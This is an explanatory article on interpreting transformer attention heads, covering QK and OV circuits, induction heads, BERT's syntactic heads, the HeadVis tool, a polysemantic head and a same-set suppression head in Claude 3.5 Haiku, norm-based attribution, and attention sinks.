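# Interpreting attention heads in transformers: which tokens a head attends to, why, and whether it matters

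## How an attention head computes its attention pattern

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models, that moves information from one position in a text to another. To continue the text "Aunt Mary", for example, a model may need a name that appeared forty words earlier, and only attention heads can move that information to the current position. For each text, a head computes a table of numbers called its attention pattern, which sets how much each position draws on the positions before it.

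Researchers have looked at these tables since transformers were introduced. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and remarked that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the arithmetic of a head to separate the part that determines where it attends from the part that determines what it copies. Much of the later work on interpreting heads uses their notation.

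### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through alternating attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs (96 of each in GPT-3). An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel and carry information between positions. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. The logits set the probabilities of the next token.

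Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received, so the vector at a position is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added there. This sum is called the residual stream. Reading from it means multiplying it by a matrix, and writing to it means adding a vector. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates carry no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model.

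Most transformers also normalise the vector just before a layer uses it. This step can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, except for dividing each position's vector by a single number. The formulas below leave out this division.

### From two vectors to an attention weight

Each head has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$, the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ each map a residual-stream vector of length $d_{\text{model}}$ to a shorter vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The output matrix $W_O$ maps a vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$ back to length $d_{\text{model}}$. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with a $d_{\text{model}}$ of 512 and a $d_{\text{head}}$ of 64, so each head could use only part of the information in the residual stream.

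Take a query position, the token that attends, with residual-stream vector $x_q$, and a key position, a token that it may attend to, with vector $x_k$. The head forms a query vector $W_Q x_q$ and a key vector $W_K x_k$, takes their dot product and divides by the square root of $d_{\text{head}}$:

$$s(q,k) = \frac{x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The result is the attention score. Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ as follows. If the entries of the two short vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$. With 64 entries, a typical dot product is therefore about 8 in size, and dividing by 8 brings it to about 1.

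The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the score only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the head's QK circuit. The query and key vectors are therefore not uniquely determined, since rotating both in the same way leaves every score unchanged. The product is generally not symmetric, so a word can behave quite differently as a query and as a key. The score's most useful property is that it is bilinear. If $x_k$ is a sum of two vectors, the score is the sum of the scores each vector would get separately, and the same is true for $x_q$. Methods that trace a score back to its causes rely heavily on this property.

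A model that predicts each token from the ones before it must not look ahead. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity. A function called softmax then turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s(q,k)}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s(q,j)}}$$

The weights for one query are positive and sum to 1. The attention pattern is the set of these weights for every query in the text. Because the denominator includes the scores of all the permitted keys, a key can lose weight without any change in its own score if another key's score rises.

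Apart from the mask, these formulas do not take token order into account. To include it, the original transformer adds a vector that depends on the token's position to each embedding, while many later models rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position (rotary position encoding).

An invented example shows the arithmetic. The prompt is "I was visiting Aunt Mary Sue and Aunt Sally. At noon, Aunt Mary", adapted from one given to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that every word is one token, that $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64, and that the last "Mary" divides its attention among only three of the earlier tokens.

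| Key token | Dot product | Score (divided by 8) | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | 32 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Sally | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| visiting | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

The score for "Sue" is 2 higher than the score for "Sally", so its weight is about 7.4 times as large. If the head had not divided by 8, "Sue" would have received more than 99.9999% of the attention. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this saturation harmed unscaled models. Where softmax is nearly flat, a small change in a score barely changes the weights, so training gets almost no gradient.

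### What the head writes, and why it separates from where the head attends

Once it has the weights, the head multiplies each key position's vector by $W_V$, averages the results according to the weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$. All of these operations are linear, so they collapse into one sum:

$$h_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the OV circuit. At the last "Mary" the head adds $0.844\,W_{OV}x_{\text{Sue}} + 0.114\,W_{OV}x_{\text{Sally}} + 0.042\,W_{OV}x_{\text{visiting}}$ to the residual stream. The other heads in the layer add their own vectors too. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) describes this step as concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. This is equivalent to summing a separate contribution from each head, because the output matrix can be split into one block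 per head.

For given inputs, the weights in the formula for $h_q$ depend only on $W_{QK}$, and the vectors they multiply depend only on $W_{OV}$. Replacing a head's OV circuit with any other matrix would therefore not change its attention pattern on those inputs. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which one runs the model, records every attention pattern, and then runs it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens (normalisation aside), so one can multiply the matrices to find what each token contributed. Elhage and colleagues began with small models without MLPs because MLPs break this linearity and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

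In a model with a single attention layer, the embedding and unembedding matrices can be used to turn $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ into two separate tables over vocabulary tokens. The QK table shows how strongly each query token favours each key token, and the OV table shows how attending to a token changes the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to read directly. One way to summarise the OV table is by the signs of its eigenvalues, since mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that attended tokens raise their own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were copying heads. The measure is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens that it should copy.

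The separation also causes a characteristic kind of error, because the query token affects a head's output only through the attention weights. A head that attends to "keep" with a given weight writes the same vector whether the query is "in" or "at". A head that helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also push it towards "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in their one-layer models.

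### How heads in different layers combine

A head's QK and OV circuits are independent only when its input vectors are held fixed. In a model with multiple layers, those vectors include the output of heads in earlier layers, so one head's OV circuit can affect the input to a later head's QK circuit.

The example needs exactly this. The word "Sue" on its own carries no information about the word before it, so how could a head favour "Sue" *because* it followed "Mary"? Suppose that a head in an earlier layer attends from every token to the one just before it and writes a trace of that token. The residual stream at "Sue" then holds two things, the embedding of "Sue" and a record that "Mary" came before. The later head's key matrix can read the record, and its query matrix can read the identity of the present token, which is also "Mary". By bilinearity the match adds its own term to the score:

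$$\frac{x_q^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\, e_{\text{Mary}}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $e_{\text{Mary}}$ is the embedding of the first "Mary" and the earlier head gives it a weight of 1. Heads that find a continuation in this way are known as induction heads.

The arrangement here is K-composition, in which a later head reads an earlier head's output through its key matrix. In Q-composition, the later head reads that output through its query matrix, and in V-composition, through its value matrix. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it copies. With V-composition, the pair behaves like one extra "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. Q- and K-composition can't be simplified this way because the earlier head's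 output passes through the later head's softmax.

How much do two particular heads combine? Elhage and colleagues estimate this from the weights alone. For K-composition they compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and they subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. For Q-composition they transpose $W_{QK}$, and for V-composition they put the later head's OV circuit in its place. Applied to a two-layer model, the measure at first seemed to show one first-layer head feeding the induction heads and hardly any other composition. The authors later found a bug in their software. The corrected figures kept that link but revealed more composition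 than they had reported, including a second early head, which attends to the last several tokens and on which two of the induction heads also rely. Even in a model this small, an induction head did not always depend on a single earlier head.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

If single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning, an explanation needs other units, usually features. A feature is a direction or small subspace that represents a recognisable property of the text, such as "this is a first name" or "the previous token was Mary". Models appear to use many more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. This can work if only a few features are active at once, because their directions can then overlap slightly without much interference. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason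 why single neurons so often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. What counts as one feature remains unsettled, and the units a model uses may not be the ones a person would name. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained small attention heads on data with known hidden variables and found that a head with more dimensions than it needed split a variable into independent parts, while a head with too few squeezed several variables together.

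A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train on a model's activations to find feature directions without naming them in advance. In the standard form, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers, $a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative entries with zero and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. A decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_1$, which penalises both reconstruction error and using many features at once. A variant called Top-K drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature direction,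 and the activation becomes a sum of a few such directions, a constant and an error. The features can be wrong even when the error is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, an SAE cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations all lie along one line, infinitely many Top-K SAEs rebuild them perfectly, and two of these SAEs can have feature directions that are almost perpendicular to each other's.

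### Where, why, and with what effect

The question of what a head "does" can mean any of three things. One is where the head attends, which the attention pattern shows completely for a given text. For example, 0.844 of the attention from the last "Mary" goes to "Sue".

It is harder to tell why the head attends there, because many different matches could have produced the score of 4. The head may have found the token that once followed "Mary", or it may favour the names of aunts, or names of any kind. Freezing the attention patterns is convenient but does not answer this question. Ameisen and colleagues froze them when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends in "Aunt". Their method linked the prediction "Sally" to the earlier token "Sally", but did not explain why any head had attended to that token. They describe the result as missing "the entire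 interesting story". The follow-up by Kamath and colleagues therefore calculates separately where a head's attention scores come from and how the model uses the resulting attention.

How much the attention to "Sue" affects the output depends on the vector $W_{OV}x_{\text{Sue}}$ that the head writes and on what every later layer does with it. The attention weight and score alone don't determine this effect. If the OV circuit maps $x_{\text{Sue}}$ to a vector close to zero, hardly any information about "Sue" reaches the last "Mary" through this head, even though the weight on "Sue" is still 0.844.

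## What attention patterns show when read directly

A head's attention pattern is the easiest part of it to inspect. Running the model once on a text produces every attention weight, and a reader can compare the weights with the words. Most research on a head therefore begins with its pattern. Researchers notice a regularity, name the head after it, and then look for a way to test whether the name is accurate. Many heads behave regularly, but a name taken from a pattern often describes only part of what the head does.

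### Displays and scores

The usual display is a heat map, a square grid with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. Darker cells mean larger weights. In a model with a causal mask, only the cells on and below the diagonal can differ from zero. Regular behaviour appears as a shape, such as a line immediately below the diagonal when a head always attends to the previous token. If a text contains the same paragraph twice, a head that attends to what followed the current token the first time produces a line parallel to the diagonal and about one paragraph away from it. Other displays print the text and draw lines from a chosen token to the tokens it attends to.

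The weights soon become too many to read. For a text of 128 tokens, the 144 heads of the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produce about 2.4 million of them. Researchers therefore reduce each head's patterns to a few scores. The simplest is the average weight at a fixed offset. For an offset of one token back, it is the previous-token score:

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

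where $n$ is the length of the text. A head that always gives all its attention to the preceding token scores 1.

The induction score also depends on which tokens the text contains. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the score averages the weights over every pair in which the token just before the key is the same as the token at the query:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,k)\in S} A_{qk}, \qquad S = \{(q,k): 1 < k \le q,\; t_{k-1} = t_q\}$$

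In the "Aunt Mary" example, the last "Mary" and the earlier "Sue" form such a pair, because "Sue" directly follows the first "Mary". Their weight of 0.844 would be one entry in the average. If the text also mentioned a "Mary Jane" earlier, the last "Mary" would belong to two pairs. Its attention weights cannot sum to more than 1, so the two entries would average at most 0.5 even for a perfect induction head.

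The *transformer_lens.head_detector module* in TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, measures how well a head's attention pattern fits a template, which can be any grid of expected weights. One of its two measures gives the same result whether a head puts 0.2 on one expected token and 0.8 on another or the reverse. The other distinguishes these cases, but the user must predict the exact weights.

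All these scores measure a behaviour that someone has already thought of. To find new behaviours, researchers sort a large collection of texts by the largest attention weight a head gives in each, and read those at the top. These top-activating texts are quick to interpret, but they show only the head's most extreme behaviour.

### BERT heads that follow syntax

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured attention patterns across 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so it has no causal mask and its heads can attend in both directions. Four heads gave on average more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that usually no single word received more than 10% of it.

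The figures in *What Does BERT Look At?* also include heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its direct object. To test how reliable these links were, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier. For every word in a set of newspaper sentences, they took the other word it attended to most as the head's prediction and compared it with human grammatical annotations. Related words are often adjacent, so a head could score well just by attending to a neighbour. They therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

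| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object and preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Particle and verb, as in "give up" | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The accuracy for particles is the highest in the table, but always choosing the preceding word does almost as well. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head does no better than a rule that picks the next word. Position explains much less of the direct-object head's accuracy, because no fixed distance gets even half of the cases right. No single head was good at syntax as a whole. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, such as a pronoun and an earlier name, with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a rule-based program written for the task.

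The test records which word receives the most attention, so a head can pass it with a weight only slightly larger than the rest. The test also does not show whether BERT uses the link. Clark and colleagues said they wanted to know what the model had learned, and would count a syntactic head as a finding even if a later task did not use it. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on the model, describes less favourable results, including a study in which the weights were close to uniform. It also mentions a proposal that several heads together encode relations such as the direct object, though the evidence was only qualitative.

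### Previous-token heads and induction heads

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell why a head found the right word, because grammar, meaning and position all favour some words over others. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) removed these cues by testing heads on random tokens. They generated a sequence of 25 tokens, repeated it four times, and calculated a prefix-matching score, which measures how much each token attends to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. Attending to plausible next words does not raise a head's score, because no word is plausible in a random sequence.

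By their definition, an induction head must also copy, meaning that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. To measure copying, they computed the head's direct effect on the logits, kept only the increases, calculated the share that went to the attended token, and rescaled that share to run from -1 to 1. The prefix-matching score tests the head's QK circuit, while the copying score tests its OV circuit. The previous-token score identifies the earlier heads that induction heads usually rely on.

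Olsson and colleagues scored the heads of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. Induction heads appeared abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in the larger models. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. Before it, their prediction error was less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th; afterward, it was about 0.4 nats lower. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in sequence, did not form induction heads and missed most of the improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key vector could include part of the previous token's key vector, one-layer models improved too. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump. For large models the evidence is only correlational, because Olsson and colleagues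 removed individual heads only from small ones.

A high prefix-matching score still leaves much open about a head. Three heads from the 13-billion-parameter model all passed the test on random tokens:

| Behaviour on meaningful text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier phrases word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps to translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
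| Matches lines that follow the same template | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues tested the last of these heads on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions in earlier lines of the same type, often skipping lines that shared a word but were of a different type. A reader could not have predicted this from the head's score on random tokens.

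Heads with the same attention pattern can also have opposite effects. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with good prefix matching but a negative copying score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses prefix matching alone to identify induction heads, on the argument that it is the more specific of the two signs. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more on this test, and some reached 0.98. Prefix matching may well be a sufficient sign for most of these heads, but heads with negative copying scores would also pass the test.

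The attention pattern also doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it. Induction heads usually work by K-composition with a previous-token head, but Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another mechanism, in which an earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The later head then attends to the position after that one. The two mechanisms would look alike on a heat map.

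Weak prefix-matching scores deserve particular caution, because a faint induction pattern can arise simply when information about the previous token is available. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models that still showed some prefix matching although their training did not directly favour copying from context. In another of the paper's experiments, the output of a layer with previous-token heads was taken from a partly trained model and inserted into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though those heads were untrained.

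### HeadVis and the current practice

A test written for one behaviour cannot reveal what else a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that Anthropic built to study heads across a broad range of text, with examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A program first runs a large set of ordinary texts through the model and computes scores for every head. The user views the heads on a scatter plot of any two of these scores and picks one with an extreme value. The tool then displays texts in which that head attends strongly. The colour of each token shows the largest weight it gives as a query, and pointing at the token shows which tokens it attends to. The user can also see which query and key tokens rank highest by average attention, and can type in new sentences to check a guess. For a single query-key pair, QK attribution lists the features that contributed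 to the attention score. A similar calculation for the OV circuit lists the features the head writes.

The public code, Anthropic's *headvis*, divides the texts into ten bands by the strength of the head's attention, so users can look beyond the strongest examples. When it computes maximum weights, it skips the first position, which attracts attention in many heads whatever the text is about. Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (June 2026) that the website Neuronpedia had made the tool available for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. To demonstrate it, they sorted the 192 heads of the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B by induction score and examined one of the highest-scoring heads. In a text that kept repeating the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attended from each piece of the name to the piece that had followed an earlier occurrence of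 it.

HeadVis computes its induction score on ordinary text, whereas the prefix-matching score uses random tokens. The HeadVis score therefore reflects a head's normal use, but ordinary text also contains the cues that random tokens exclude. The score counts only exact repetitions of a token, so it largely misses the heads Luger and colleagues found in the middle layers, which follow the same scheme but match on something looser, such as a rhyme.

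### A head with three unrelated jobs

One of the heads they examined was the line-width head, already named in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). That paper studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. The line-width head, in an early layer, helps with the first step. It attends from a newline to the previous one and computes the length of the line between them, using information from character-counting heads in the layer before.

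Luger and colleagues saw two more behaviours when they ran the head on a broad sample of text. The model's vocabulary splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they examined.

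People can see three separate behaviours where the head's own computation makes no distinction, since different tokens may produce nearly the same query and key vectors. Luger and colleagues tested for this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the token pairs for which the head wrote the largest output vectors and ran PCA separately on the queries, keys and outputs. They then coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, such as "the key is '1' and the query is a three-digit number". The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Researchers call a head with several distinct behaviours polysemantic.

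Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a hint. The directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the attention score, and two behaviours may differ only in directions that PCA has dropped. Here the clusters agreed with the tokens, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the head has three separate behaviours. A stricter test would split the head into three simpler ones and check that together they reproduce it.

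In the examples, the head always attended from a year's three-digit ending to a "1". QK attribution agreed, pairing a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the particular ending. Both results fitted a rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in one fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the patterns nor the attributions had indicated a limit, and the researchers report it without an explanation. Reading more examples would have been a slow way to find it, because each example tests a single year, and years that get only weak attention don't appear among the texts where the head is most active.

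### A head that attends to the odd one out

The next head, from a middle layer, was harder to interpret. The query and key tokens with the highest average attention were mostly places, along with some names of people and sports teams. In one text, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is more closely associated with, which doesn't fit the obvious guess that the head links teams with their players.

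Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to explore the reverse idea. The head attended more from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference among the five would do so about 20% of the time.

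The cause is visible in the query and key vectors. Luger and colleagues used short neutral sentences to compute the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, then subtracted the average country query and the average city key to isolate the differences. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and -1 for opposite ones. The mean similarity was -0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head applies its matrices, a country and its own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together turn a positive relation into a negative one.

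These figures suggest that the head attends to a foreign city because it suppresses the country's own cities, not because it detects foreign ones. The foreign city's score hardly changes, while the scores of the country's own cities fall. Softmax then shifts the attention they lose to the other keys, including the foreign city. Luger and colleagues therefore call the behaviour same-set suppression.

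Luger and colleagues then returned to the sampled texts and found that the rule explained only some of them. Some texts did not involve places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The 98% figure is for sentences written to a template, and they conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does, even with places.

### Why the head attended to the word "a"

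In one sampled text that had looked like noise, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" has no connection with places, so a reader who relied on the tokens would probably set the example aside.

QK attribution suggested a different reading, because the pair of features that contributed most to the score was Ivory Coast at the query and Zambia at the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity, shortly before the phrase. Luger and colleagues ranked all the model's heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to that name, and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the suppression head reads. When the text reached Ivory Coast, the residual stream at "a" already held information about Zambia that the earlier head had copied there. This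 is K-composition, the same arrangement that lets an induction head find "Sue" after "Mary".

If the head suppresses members of the same set, swapping Ivory Coast for Zambia should remove the attention. The swap nearly did, cutting the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, gave 0.10, and the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. So a Zambian query suppresses the attention, as the hypothesis predicts, but the median for the other countries was also far below 0.87. Some of that 0.87 must come from something more specific to Ivory Coast, which the rule does not cover. The swap also tests only the query side of the explanation, while the account of how Zambia features reached "a" comes from reading the earlier head's weights and outputs.

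In a model's middle layers, much of the information that shapes a token's key vector came from other tokens, which limits what anyone can infer from the token's identity. Heads in early layers are easier to interpret from the tokens they attend to because earlier heads have had less opportunity to add information from other tokens.

Narrow prompts mislead in a different way. They can establish that a head *has* a behaviour, and they can reveal its exact boundary, as the sweep of years did, but they cannot show how much of the head's activity the behaviour accounts for. They can also miss other behaviours. A study of line breaking, for example, was unlikely to reveal how a head treats years, and none of the texts that most strongly activated a head known for picking multiple-choice answers contained a multiple-choice question. A broad sample corrects for this, but it mostly suggests hypotheses,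 which still have to be tested with prompts that could prove them wrong. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) likewise treats attention patterns in general as a useful source of hypotheses, and argues that claims about what drives the model's behaviour need interventions.

Luger and colleagues also point to a behaviour that their own examples could not have revealed. A head might attend to one type of token whenever it is present and to another type only when the first is missing. It could do this just by giving the first type higher scores, because softmax divides attention according to the relative scores of the tokens present. Anyone who studies one query and one key at a time would see two ordinary preferences and miss the priority between them.

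## Why a large attention weight can have little influence

An attended token contributes its attention weight times the vector $W_{OV}x_k$ to a head's output, and that vector may be close to zero even when the weight is large. A large contribution may still carry information about some other token. In a long text, quite different attention weights could often have produced exactly the same output.

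### The vector that the weight multiplies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution instead of the weight alone:

$$\lVert A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k \rVert = A_{qk}\, \lVert W_{OV}\, x_k \rVert$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary length of a vector, also called its norm. An invented head that attends to three tokens shows how far the two measures can diverge:

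| Token | Attention weight | Norm of $W_{OV}x_k$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The first token receives 80% of the attention but accounts for only about a tenth of the summed contributions. The second token receives less than a fifth as much attention but accounts for about three quarters of the sum.

BERT has heads much like this one. Clark and colleagues noticed that many of its heads give very large weights to the separator, a special token at the end of each passage, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. Kobayashi and colleagues used the same Wikipedia data and found that the separators' contributions were small. Separators with larger weights also tended to have smaller vector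 norms. The correlation between the two rankings was -0.69, where -1 would mean exactly opposite orders, compared with -0.25 for commas and periods and -0.06 for ordinary words.

The weight on an ordinary word is therefore almost unrelated to the length of the vector it multiplies. In most heads these lengths varied moderately, with a standard deviation of about 22% of the mean. In the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two tokens with equal weights could differ in size more than tenfold. Common words tended to have short vectors. The correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, these correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly through its OV circuits, whose effect does not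 appear in attention patterns.

However, norms don't measure direction. Two contributions of length 0.30 that point in opposite directions cancel, yet a display of norms would mark both tokens as important. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

There is a less obvious problem when the vectors share a component. Suppose that $W_{OV}x_k = c + d_k$ for every token, where $c$ is the same throughout. Because the weights sum to 1, the head writes

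$$h_q = c + \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, d_k$$

and $c$ appears in the output wherever the head attends. If $c$ is long and the $d_k$ are short, every token has a large norm, but moving attention from one token to another changes very little.

### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention from many queries although it usually has little meaning. In models that predict the next token, the sink is most often the first token of the text, commonly a special token marking the beginning.

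*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so the sinks don't depend on the text making sense. That threshold is fairly lenient, but *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.8 and still found sinks in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 78% in the 405-billion version.

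The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on its own embedding. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that from an early layer onward this vector was far longer than those of other tokens, because a few of its coordinates were enormous. Normalisation then makes the other coordinates very small. The resulting key is short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The attention score depends on the dot product of query and key, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Here the high cosine more than makes up for the short key, so the first token gets a high score from almost any query, much as if the head had added a constant to its score. Its value vector is also short, so the attention it receives has little effect on the output.

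An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this account well. When they gave models texts of a single token repeated many times, the sinks disappeared in the Llama and Mistral models. These models encode position only by rotating queries and keys, so identical tokens at the start of a text have identical residual-stream vectors at every layer. Every position then has the enormous coordinates, and attention spreads across the positions. GPT-2 XL adds a separate position vector to each embedding, which keeps the first token distinct, and 62% of its heads still had a sink.

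Training produces this arrangement because softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head that has nothing to copy must still attend to something. Attending to a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-text token has the shortest. Gu and colleagues tested the role of softmax more directly by replacing it with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight separately and does not require the weights to sum to 1. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters this way, and no attention sinks formed.

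Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks serve a broader purpose. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions may become too similar to be useful. Heads that attend to a sink slow this mixing. If so, sinks should be more common in models trained on longer texts. They found this in small models that differed only in the length of their training texts, with hardly any sinks at a length of 128 tokens. They also changed one word in a text given to Gemma, for example from "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model when they had removed the beginning-of-text token. That comparison is harder to interpret, because removing a token that a model relies on can disrupt it in other ways. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that writes almost nothing also mixes almost no information between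 positions.

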